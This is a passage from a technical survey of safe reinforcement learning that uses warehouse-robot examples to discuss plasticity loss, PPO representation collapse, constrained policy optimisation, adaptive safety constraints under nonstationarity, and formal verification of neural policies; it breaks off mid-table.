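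Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward an agent loses by avoiding danger. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, a fear penalty with weight λ lowers the average reward per step by at most λε. At ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 with λ = 0.5 and at most 0.4 with λ = 40. With λ = 40, the bound becomes useless once ε reaches 0.025, because it then equals the maximum reward. The bound assumes an accurate fear model and an agent that finds the best policy under the penalty. It does not limit the number of accidents and, unlike methods that certify limits on forgetting, does not guarantee that earlier behaviour survives an update.

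Updates to the Q-network cannot alter the fear model's features, because the fear model is a separate network. But the fear model learns only from catastrophes that have already happened and that someone can identify afterwards. A designer can generate as many of these as they want in a simulator, but in a warehouse the first example of each kind would be a real accident.

### Losing the ability to learn

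A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new targets. Unlike forgetting, which damages old skills, plasticity loss prevents the agent from acquiring new ones or relearning what it forgot. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) provides the most extensive evidence.

In the first experiment, image-recognition networks trained on a long series of tasks. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, after training on 1,200 images. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear classifier, or worse.

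The researchers then trained PPO to make a simulated ant-like robot walk, changing the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the friction first changed, then got worse with each change. When the friction stayed the same, the average return rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. By then, most of the network's units had become dormant, contributing almost nothing to the output. Plasticity loss can therefore occur even in a constant environment, because the agent's changing behaviour keeps changing its training data.

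Penalising large weights reduced the problem, but the weights then became so small that the ant could not settle on a good way of walking. Combining a slight penalty with continual backpropagation worked best. Continual backpropagation measures how much each unit contributes to the next layer and occasionally gives the least useful unit new random input weights. The unit's output weights start at zero, so the replacement adds nothing to the output at first. In one image-recognition experiment, the method replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. When friction was constant, the ant trained with continual backpropagation kept improving for the full 50 million steps.

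Continual backpropagation could make a robot less safe by replacing units that respond to rare events. It keeps a running average of each unit's contribution, and with the decay rate that Dohare and colleagues used, the average falls below 1% of its earlier value after 500 steps without activity. A unit that responds only to a person on the floor would be inactive most of the time, so the method might replace it first. These tests measured only accuracy and return, which would not reveal the loss of a rare response.

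Other remedies also address only part of the problem. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that DQN and a stronger variant, Rainbow, learned poorly in a series of changing tasks, and only a tiny fraction of their units stayed active. A different activation function preserved more plasticity, but the agents still forgot what they had learned. Juliani and Ash (2024) tested remedies on agents that learn only from their current policy's experience, as PPO does, in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Several remedies developed for other kinds of training failed, and some did worse than no remedy. Methods that they call "regenerative" helped consistently.

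### What causes plasticity loss?

*AltNet* (2025) describes the cause of plasticity loss as unknown, while *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) presents a theory with two causal mechanisms and a remedy based on it. Researchers also measure plasticity in different ways. *AltNet* uses performance as a proxy, but a low return can have other causes. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) uses the share of the remaining loss that a fixed number of gradient steps removes. By this measure, a network that cuts its loss by half, from 0.10 to 0.05, is more plastic than one that cuts its loss by a fifth, from 2.0 to 1.6.

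One explanation links plasticity loss to churn. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, studied the matrix of neural tangent kernel values for every pair of states in a sample. Its rank is roughly the number of independent ways in which updates can change the network's outputs. They found that as agents lose plasticity, this rank falls and churn gets worse. If only one such way remains, the network cannot raise its estimate for an empty aisle without also changing its estimate for an aisle with a worker, so it churns more and learns less. A version of CHAIN for continual learning helped prevent the fall in rank and improved learning on four groups of benchmarks. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* addresses the same two symptoms with a new type of layer, part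 of which stays fixed.

The symptoms do not always occur together. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tested a version of PPO that resets dormant units. This version kept the number of dormant units near zero in a series of grid-world tasks but still lost kernel rank, which counting dormant units alone would not have revealed. The neuroevolution methods, which select among randomly altered networks instead of following gradients, lost no kernel rank in any of the tasks.

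Some late failures have causes other than plasticity loss. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations and actions in three simulated control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as observation noise increased. In the hardest noisy settings, though, unstable value learning did more damage than plasticity loss. Combining two remedies, resets and layer normalisation, worked less well than resets alone at every level of observation noise.

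Almost all this evidence comes from simulations, but Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) also ran policies on a real seven-joint robot arm. Their paper, *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studies how plasticity loss in PPO depends on the spread of the random variation in the agent's actions, which engineers usually choose with exploration in mind.

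### Representation collapse in PPO

PPO agents can lose everything they have learned, even though PPO's clipping is meant to keep each new policy close to the old one. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) traced such failures to the features of the policy network. They focused on the last hidden layer, which the network uses to compute action probabilities, and tracked four measures.

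| Measure | What it records | Change as the features deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Feature rank | Number of directions that hold 99% of the variation in the layer's output over a batch | Falls |
| Dead units | Units whose output is the same for every state in the batch | Rises |
| Pre-activation norm | Size of the layer's values before the activation function | Rises |
| Capacity loss | Error that remains after a fixed amount of training to copy a random network | Rises |

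If four directions account for 90%, 9.5%, 0.4% and 0.1% of the variation, the feature rank is 2, because the first two together account for 99.5%. A low rank is not always bad, since an encoder has to discard irrelevant differences. In the Atari games, which have roughly eight or more actions, the trouble began when the rank of a 512-unit layer fell to single digits.

Moalla and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games and four simulated walking or hopping robots. They trained each robot with each of two activation functions, which made eight robot set-ups. They used standard network designs and settings, but varied how many times PPO went over each batch: 4, 6 or 8 times for Atari, and 10, 15 or 20 for the robots. More passes produce more updates from the same data. They ran each configuration five times.

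The feature rank fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot set-ups. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and for three of the four robots. Extra passes made the collapse happen sooner, but in two of the games, agents with the standard four passes also collapsed when training went on for long enough.

In the Atari games, nearly all the units in the layer were dead after a collapse. The action probabilities then depended only on a constant in the final layer, so they were the same in every state, and the agent chose almost at random. This is the most extreme form of aliasing. A warehouse robot with this problem would behave the same way in front of a person, a wall and an open aisle. Engineers often monitor a policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, because low entropy can mean that the agent has stopped exploring. Entropy was high after these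 collapses, so a check for low entropy would have missed them.

The agents did not recover from the collapse. Capacity loss rose sharply around that time, and the networks could no longer make much progress on PPO's objective. But the features had deteriorated gradually beforehand, so feature rank might serve as an early warning.

### Why clipping does not prevent the collapse

Clipping applies to each state separately, so after a good action's probability ratio reaches the limit in one state, updates on other states can still push it further. Moalla and colleagues analyse this using a network with only one live unit.

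Suppose the robot can turn left or right at two junctions, x and y, and turning left is the better choice at both. The remaining feature has the value 1 at x and 2 at y. Each action has one weight, and d is the weight for "left" minus the weight for "right". The probability of turning left is then

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),  p(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2d))

Both probabilities start at 0.5, so clipping at a ratio of 1.2 takes effect when a probability reaches 0.6. Suppose PPO trains on x in small steps.

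| d | p(x) | Ratio at x | p(y) | Ratio at y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.203 | 0.550 | 1.10 | 0.600 | 1.20 |
| 0.405 | 0.600 | 1.20 | 0.692 | 1.38 |

At d = 0.203, p(y) reaches its clipping limit, so updates on junction y stop. Updates on x continue until p(x) reaches 0.6, raising p(y) to 0.692. Clipping does not lower p(y) again, because the gradient is zero for a good action above the limit.

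If the feature were −1 at y, the same updates on x would lower p(y) to 0.4, although turning left is the better choice there too. With two live units and the latent states (1, 0) and (0, 2), updates on x would not affect y, and clipping would work as intended. Clipping therefore depends on features that keep different states apart, and it becomes less effective as the rank falls. Updates that escape the limit can then degrade the features further, which weakens clipping even more.

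Moalla and colleagues' training runs fit this account. While the features were rich, their quality had no significant relation to how far the probability ratios went beyond the limits. Around a collapse, the ratios that crossed the lower limit fell far below it. Tightening the limits with smaller values of ε did not consistently delay the collapse.

Clipping has two further gaps, even with good features. Tang and Berseth point out that an update can move the policy outside the trust region in states that are not in the current batch, including states from earlier batches. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that clipping checks only the action the agent took. Suppose an update changes a robot's probabilities of turning left, turning right and stopping from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. If the robot turned left, the ratio is 1 and clipping has no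 effect, although 30% of the probability has moved from turning right to stopping.

### Proximal Feature Optimization

Moalla and colleagues' remedy, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), limits changes to the features as well as to the action probabilities. For each state in the batch, it adds a penalty to PPO's loss equal to the squared change in the last hidden layer's pre-activations (the values before the activation function) since the robot collected the batch. If two pre-activations move from 1.0 and −0.5 to 1.3 and −0.9, the penalty is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. PFO penalizes changes in pre-activations because a dead unit passes no gradient back, so a penalty on its output could not revive it.

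The researchers tested PFO on the games and robots with the worst collapses. In the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame, no agent with PFO collapsed in 15 runs per game. Feature rank was higher, fewer units died, and the probability ratios stayed closer to the limits. Changing how the features develop also changed the outcome, which supports the claim that poor features contribute to the collapse. Moalla and colleagues make that causal claim mainly for the period around a collapse, not for all of training.

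They also let the policy and the value function share an encoder, as many PPO agents do. Sharing helped in Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent. In Gravitar, where they are rare, the rank collapsed completely and so did performance. When the researchers hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, sharing became harmful there too. A robot that gets a reward only when it reaches the dock might have the same problem. Resetting the optimiser's running averages for each batch improved the features in the Atari games but did not reliably prevent collapse.

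The networks in these tests were small, with no memory and no normalisation layers, so the results may not carry over to larger modern agents. PFO also compares the features only with those at the start of the current batch. If the features drift by 0.01 per batch in a constant direction, they will have moved by 100 after 10,000 batches, even though each penalty was small. A shield trained on the robot's latent states at the time of testing could therefore stop detecting hazards.

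## Exploring and adapting while the environment changes

An agent learns from experience to avoid a hazard, but gathering that experience can cause accidents. A changing environment makes this problem worse because old experience goes out of date. If a warehouse floor gets a slicker coating, a robot's data on stopping distances no longer apply, and the robot can collect new data only by braking on the new surface.

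Safe exploration means respecting safety constraints both while the agent is learning and afterwards. Leike and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where a robot must cross an island without touching the water. The agents received their distance from the nearest water at every step. Both deep reinforcement learning agents learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm could treat the distance as a constraint.

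In another of their gridworlds, agents learned to reach a goal on the far side of a lava lake, gaining 50 points for reaching it and losing 1 for each step. After the researchers moved the edges of the lake by one cell, some agents headed straight for the lava, and the agents' average returns fell to −72.5 and −78.5.

### Limiting the average cost

An MDP with one or more limits on expected cost is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the agent's problem as

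maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the policy's expected return, J_C(π) is its expected discounted cost and d is the limit.

Suppose scraping a shelf has a cost of 1, hitting a worker has a cost of 100, and the average cost per shift may not exceed 1, with no discounting. A slow policy scrapes one shelf every shift. A fast policy hits a worker in one shift out of 100 and does no damage in the rest. Both have an average cost of 1, so both meet the limit. If the fast policy delivers more bins, it is the better solution to the CMDP.

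The designer could instead limit the probability of a costly shift, for example by allowing at most 2% of shifts to cost more than 5. The fast policy still complies, and would do so even if hitting a worker cost 10,000. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a stricter condition:

(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)²

Here σ² is the variance of the cost and ε is the permitted probability of exceeding the cost limit ℓ. The mean cost μ must also not exceed ℓ. A policy that meets both conditions exceeds ℓ with probability at most ε, whatever the distribution of its costs. The fast policy fails because its variance is 0.01 × 100² − 1² = 99, so the left side is 49 × 99 = 4,851 and the right side is (5 − 1)² = 16. The slow policy passes because its cost never varies.

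This condition also rejects some policies that meet the probability limit, which lowers the return. In a simulated ant task with a limited battery, Tangri and Calliess allowed 2% of episodes to exceed the energy limit. Their method exceeded it in only 0.2% of episodes and earned an average return of 81. A less conservative method exceeded the limit in 3.0% of episodes and earned 203. For the policies their method learned, assuming a normal distribution of costs gave a predicted violation rate about two million times lower than the real one.

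### What constrained training guarantees, and when

A common way to train under a cost limit is to subtract a weighted cost from the reward. The algorithm raises the weight when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Achiam and colleagues point out that this guarantees compliance only once training has converged. In one of their tests, a simulated ant stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update. Its cost then rose faster than the weight could adjust.

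A high starting weight prevented violations in a simpler task but could greatly reduce the return. Fixed weights were also hard to choose. With a weight of 1, the ant incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) aims to keep every policy during training close to the limit. Each update maximises the predicted return while keeping the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy within a trust region. The predictions use data from the old policy, so they can be wrong, but Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the new policy's cost:

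J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε_C / (1 − γ)²

δ is the size of the trust region. ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. With δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, the cost can exceed the limit by 1.3 if γ = 0.9 and by 140 if γ = 0.99. If no step costs more than 1, the total discounted cost at γ = 0.99 can never exceed 100, so the second bound is useless.

Tangri and Calliess note that the bound also does not account for errors in estimating costs from a finite sample. Achiam and colleagues expect the practical algorithm to break the limit occasionally. When no update within the trust region can satisfy the limit, the algorithm makes an update that only reduces cost. In their simulations, CPO kept the cost close to the limit for most of training. They also added a safety margin by counting the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state as an extra cost. *Near-Optimal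 Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) obtains strict compliance in a similar way, by planning with a tighter limit than the real one, but this sacrifices some reward.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) proves a stronger result for its algorithm, SOOPER. With high probability, the policy used in every learning episode meets the limit on expected cost. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy that is already safe. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, SOOPER switches to the cautious policy. For example, with a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 4, SOOPER allows the action if the estimate is 5 but not if it is 7 (ignoring discounting).

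SOOPER tries out riskier behaviour in a learned model of the environment. A simulated episode ends whenever a cautious fallback policy would have to take over, so the agent learns to do its task without needing that policy.

The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the model's error margins contain the true dynamics, and that the dynamics never change. SOOPER keeps all its past data and uses them to narrow the range of plausible models. If the floor coating changed, the old data could leave the model with narrow error margins around the wrong dynamics, and the cautious policy might also brake too late.

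### How much change a guarantee can absorb

Some theoretical guarantees allow for change, but they weaken as the amount of change grows. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures change with a variation budget, the total change in rewards and transition probabilities from one episode to the next, and compares the agent with the best policy for each episode. One response to change is to restart learning, which removes stale estimates but can also remove what the agent knows about hazards that have not changed.

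*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) studies a simpler problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses from the same set of options. Let C be the total distance, over all rounds, between the actual constraints and a fixed reference. If C is known, the total constraint violation over T rounds grows at most roughly as √T + C. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, or 0.01 per round, and this average shrinks as T grows. If the constraints are 0.1 away from the reference in every round, C is 1,000, which adds about 0.1 per round to the bound no matter how long the agent learns.

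### Three robots that must keep adapting

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested how existing methods cope with abrupt changes. Two simulated running robots, a "cheetah" and an "ant", lost or regained legs every million steps, while their speed limit stayed the same. A simulated robot arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug, and its task changed every 2 million steps.

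The researchers compared eight methods, with five runs each. Some used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which reduces forgetting by penalising changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks. Safe EWC, one of the researchers' own methods, also subtracts five times the cost from the reward. The table shows five of the eight methods. The cheetah's cost counts steps above the speed limit, and the arm's cost adds up the tilt of the mug in degrees.

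| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO with an adjustable cost weight | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

Safe EWC gave the best balance for the cheetah, and its cost for the ant was 312, compared with 886 for CPO and 9,181 for PPO. But it rarely completed the arm's tasks. The arm's costs also varied so much that small differences between them mean little. PPO's standard deviation across runs and tasks was more than twice its average.

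A method can have a low cost without having learned to be safe, because a robot that runs badly seldom breaks a speed limit. One method that replayed old experience had a low cost on the cheetah, 667, but its reward was also low, at 505.

When the arm trained with CPO switched from the tap to the button, it began tipping the mug much more often, although the rule about the mug had not changed. This happened again when the button task returned. Safe EWC avoided these spikes, but possibly only because it did so little of the task. An agent that meets its safety limit at the end of one task can therefore exceed it at the start of the next.

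Two variations on EWC failed to improve safety. In one, the researchers reduced the protection for weights associated with costly behaviour, so that the agent could unlearn it. The cheetah's cost was 6,294, about the same as with ordinary EWC. In the other, they added the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, and every reported figure matched ordinary EWC exactly. They suggest that the cost term was too weak, but it probably had no effect on the update at all, because a recorded cost is a constant and its gradient is zero.

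For all eight methods, the researchers assumed that the agent knows when its task changes, an advantage that a deployed robot might lack. Coursey and colleagues expect gradual changes to require less adaptation but to be harder to detect.

### Adaptation speed as a safety condition

The arm's spikes came after a change and before the agent had recovered. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) proposes predicting when an agent will not recover fast enough and making it more cautious in advance.

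A context encoder network turns a window of recent transitions into a vector, the context, that describes current conditions. A second network forecasts the context ten updates later. The required adaptation, A, is the distance between the current and forecast contexts. The achievable adaptation, C, is a high quantile of the sizes of earlier changes after which the agent's violation rate stayed below a set level over a recovery period. The method computes the ratio ρ = A/C.

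Suppose the warehouse robot's context has two numbers, one for how crowded the aisles are and one for how fast the forklifts move. The current context is (0.2, 0.5) and the forecast is (0.8, 1.3). The required adaptation is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0. If the achievable adaptation is 0.8, the ratio is 1.25.

When the ratio exceeds 1, the method lowers the highest risk that it accepts for an action:

new threshold = old threshold − λ(ρ − 1)

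With an old threshold of 0.30 and λ = 0.4, the new threshold is 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.20. If driving on has an estimated risk of 0.27 and slowing down has a risk of 0.12, the robot could normally drive on but must now slow down. Once the ratio ρ passes 1.75, the threshold is below zero, no action qualifies, and the robot uses a preset fallback. The method can also subtract a penalty of weight × (ρ − 1) × risk from the training reward. In the example above, a weight of 2 would give driving on a penalty of 2 × 0.25 × 0.27 = 0.135.

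The approach works only if caution reduces the danger. Slowing down gives the robot more time to react to faster forklifts, but an aircraft that loses control effectiveness cannot stop and wait.

### The highway-merging tests

Tomashevskiy also developed LILAC+, which combines the adaptation ratio with two other rules, described in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026). One sets minimum gaps and other limits according to current and forecast traffic. The other divides the remaining cost budget among the remaining steps. With 2 units left for 100 steps, each step gets 0.02, or less if the forecast is risky or the adaptation ratio exceeds 1.

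In the main test, a simulated car merged onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed. Tomashevskiy compared LILAC+ with an unconstrained agent and with one whose safety limits stayed fixed, using 30 runs from ten random seeds.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

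Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed about two-thirds of the rest and reduced reward by a further 8%. Most of the safety benefit therefore came from having constraints at all. The test included no established safe-learning method such as CPO. The standard deviation for LILAC+ was 0.01 violations, which is impossible for whole-number counts with an average of 1.55, so each run's figure may be an average over several episodes.

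A separate experiment in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* tested the adaptation ratio alone. It ran DQN agents on the same merging task, with ten runs of 20,000 steps each. The table gives the share of steps with a violation.

| Use of the adaptation ratio | First 1,000 steps after a switch | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
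| None | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Reward penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Action filter only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Tomashevskiy concludes that the combined method helps mainly soon after a change. But traffic conditions had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so each 1,000-step window contained about 500 switches. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the measurements do not show recovery from an isolated switch. Without the method, violations were no more common just after a switch than later, so there was no early increase for the method to prevent.

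Two rows of the table are also inconsistent with the stated definitions. For the penalty alone and for the filter alone, the table lists a lower violation rate for the worst 1,000 steps than for the average 1,000 steps after a switch, which is impossible under those definitions. This makes it hard to say which use of the ratio works best. The paper also does not report how well the cars completed the merge, so some of the gain may come from excessive caution.

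### When the forecast is wrong

The method's main weakness is that the agent must also learn the context and the forecast. If the encoder gives a dry floor and a slick floor the same context, the predicted size of a change from one to the other is zero. The ratio is then also zero, so the robot does not become more cautious.

Tomashevskiy trains the encoder to predict the next state, which should encourage it to represent differences in dynamics. The software also records the distance between each forecast context and the one the encoder later computes. Tomashevskiy gives no figures for this error, arguing that the method should be judged mainly by whether it reduces violations. Even a small error would not rule out aliasing, because if both floors have the same context, the robot will slide even though the forecast is perfect.

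The LILAC+ test largely bypassed this problem because its context detector read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the results show how adaptive constraints perform when the current context is known. Tomashevskiy says the safety properties of LILAC+ depend on accurate detection and prediction, limits on how fast conditions change, correct constraints and an available safe action. Abrupt or unfamiliar changes, when a robot most needs protection, can violate these conditions.

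A missed forecast need not be disastrous, because the action filter in the driving tests estimated risk from measurable quantities, such as the gap to the next car and the time to collision. Even if the ratio wrongly stays below 1, the filter keeps its ordinary threshold. LILAC+ is more vulnerable because it also uses the context to set minimum gaps, and a wrong context could make them too small.

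The estimate of achievable adaptation can also be wrong. It uses only changes from which the agent recovered, so if the agent recovered from one change of size 0.8 and failed after nine others of the same size, the nine failures would not lower the estimate. The estimate can go out of date if further training changes the encoder's distances or if the agent loses plasticity and recovers more slowly. Tomashevskiy replies that the estimate is a practical threshold and not a measure of plasticity, which clarifies its meaning but does not keep it accurate. Updating the estimate requires the agent to go through more changes, and the agent may have accidents when it fails to recover.

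## Checking a learned policy before it acts

Engineers can examine a trained policy before it controls anything by proving limits on the network's outputs, proving properties of a simpler model of the environment, or looking inside the network for the features it uses. Only the proofs give guarantees, and these are much narrower than a guarantee that the robot is safe.

### Bounds on a two-neuron network

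Suppose a small network sets the warehouse robot's speed from its distance x to the nearest obstacle, in metres. It has two hidden neurons, each of which applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x),  h₂ = ReLU(x − 1),  speed = h₁ − h₂

The speed in metres per second equals the distance to the obstacle in metres up to 1 m, and stays at 1 m/s beyond that. An engineer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.6 m/s when the obstacle is between 1 and 2 m away. Testing a thousand distances would leave the distances between them unchecked. Interval bound propagation covers the whole range by computing bounds through the network one layer at a time. For this range, h₁ lies between 1 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The speed is h₁ − h₂, so it is at least 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 2 − 0 = 2 m/s.

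These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the limit. The true speed is exactly 1 throughout, but the upper bound combines h₁ = 2, which requires an obstacle at 2 m, with h₂ = 0, which requires one at 1 m. Intervals do not record that both neurons depend on the same distance.

Splitting the range of distances into 1 to 1.5 m and 1.5 to 2 m gives bounds on the speed of 0.5 and 1.5 for each piece. The speed therefore stays below 1.6 in both, and the proof succeeds. A branch-and-bound verifier automates this, splitting the problem until it has proved every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time.

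The bounds get looser as the network gets deeper. Take two numbers, a and b, each with a range of width 1, and a network in which every layer replaces the two numbers with their sum and their difference. Constant offsets can keep everything positive, so that the ReLUs change nothing. After two layers the values are 2a and 2b, with a true width of 2, but the interval width is 4 because it doubles at each layer. After ten layers the true width is 32 and the interval width is 1,024. Splitting the input ranges can compensate only when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of 5 inputs gives 32 pieces, but doing the same for every pixel in even a small image gives far too many to check.

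Better tools replace the intervals with linear bounds, which track how each neuron depends on the input. In the robot's network, they would give the exact speed, x − (x − 1) = 1. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best-performing tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

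### From one output to a closed loop

A bound on one output does not show where the robot will end up, because each action changes the next input. Reachability analysis starts from a set of states and bounds the actions that the policy can choose in them. It then uses a model of the environment to bound the possible next states, and repeats the process from those states. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the policy is safe for the number of steps analyzed.

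The table applies this to the docking controller described earlier, which covers half the remaining distance at each step. The robot starts somewhere between 1 and 2 m from its stopping point.

| Step | True range of distances (m) | Range with plain intervals (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 | −1.5 to 1.875 |

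A negative distance means that the robot has overshot. The robot never overshoots, but from step 2 onwards plain intervals cannot rule it out, because they combine the shortest distance with the largest move. Two of the competition's tools, CORA and NNV, use geometric shapes that preserve relations between variables, which would remove the error in this linear example. With a neural network as the policy, some error usually remains and can build up over the steps.

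An invariance proof avoids this build-up because it only has to cover one step. The engineer chooses a set of safe states and proves that every state in the set leads to another state in the set. The same argument then applies to each later step. A Lyapunov proof has the same advantage, but both proofs still depend on a model of the environment.

### What the tools could verify in 2025 and 2026

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered, one of which withdrew, and that the competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers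 built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The networks varied enormously in size.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools had to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Small pixel changes do not alter the label |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about the advice to turn |
| Cersyve, control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The system stays within a safe set |
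| LSNC, a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | A Lyapunov condition holds |

The largest network was checked for the narrowest property, which covered only images very close to a given one. The Cersyve properties cover a whole bounded state space, which is closer to what a robot needs, but the networks are tiny. In the quadrotor benchmark, a small network trained to approximate the physics replaces the real equations, so a proof applies to the approximation rather than to the equations themselves.

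The 94% success rate does not predict how well a tool would do on an engineer's own problem, because the benchmark designers chose the properties and time limits, and some removed the easy cases. One designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers trained to be robust and verifiable. It timed out after 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of them, including 14% of the properties for the worst network.

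Verifiers can also have bugs. In the 2026 competition results, 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one from the winner were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to eventually require proofs that a separate program could check.

### Specifying "pedestrian ahead"

A verifier needs a mathematical description of the inputs that a property covers. For ACAS Xu, this is a range for each of five quantities that describe the positions and motion of the aircraft. For camera images, nobody knows how to write a condition such as "pedestrian ahead" as a set of pixel values.

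Verification usually checks a property of a single photograph instead, for example that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. If a pedestrian takes a step sideways, the pixels along their outline change by far more than that. MetaRoom, a benchmark based on indoor robots, comes closer to real movement by bounding the pixel changes that camera movement causes, but the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees.

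Another approach replaces the camera with an image generator. The LinearizeNN benchmark uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A generator produces each image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs, so an engineer can easily write a property in terms of position and heading. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it excludes a person on the taxiway if the generator never produces one.

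### Checking a learned model instead

Reachability analysis needs a model of the environment, but no exact model exists for a robot working among people. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) learn a small model from the agent's experience and check that model instead.

One method starts by running a trained policy and recording what happens. An encoder compresses each state into a short string of bits, called a latent state. With 9 bits, there are 512 possible latent states. Some of the bits hold labels such as "unsafe", which the designer must be able to supply for every state. Training also produces a model of the probability of each next latent state, and a distilled policy, which is a simplified copy of the original that chooses actions from the latent state alone.

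Because the number of latent states is finite, a program called a model checker can compute the probability of failure in the learned model. Suppose that at each step in one latent state, the robot has a 90% chance of docking, a 2% chance of colliding and an 8% chance of staying in that state. The probability p that it eventually collides satisfies p = 0.02 + 0.08p, so p = 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. A model checker solves equations like this for all the latent states together.

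The result applies to the real environment only if the model is accurate. Delgrange and colleagues measure its error with a transition loss L, which is 0 if the model's probabilities for the next latent state are always right and 1 if they are completely wrong. They prove that, averaged over the states that the distilled policy visits, the failure probabilities in the model and in reality differ by at most

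γL / (1 − γ)

(These probabilities are discounted, so later failures count for less.)

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) improved the training method and checked policies for five standard control tasks with γ = 0.99. Failure meant, for example, that a pole tipped too far or a car did not reach its goal. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for the paper's measured losses.

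| Task | Latent states | Failure probability in the model | Transition loss | Largest gap under the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
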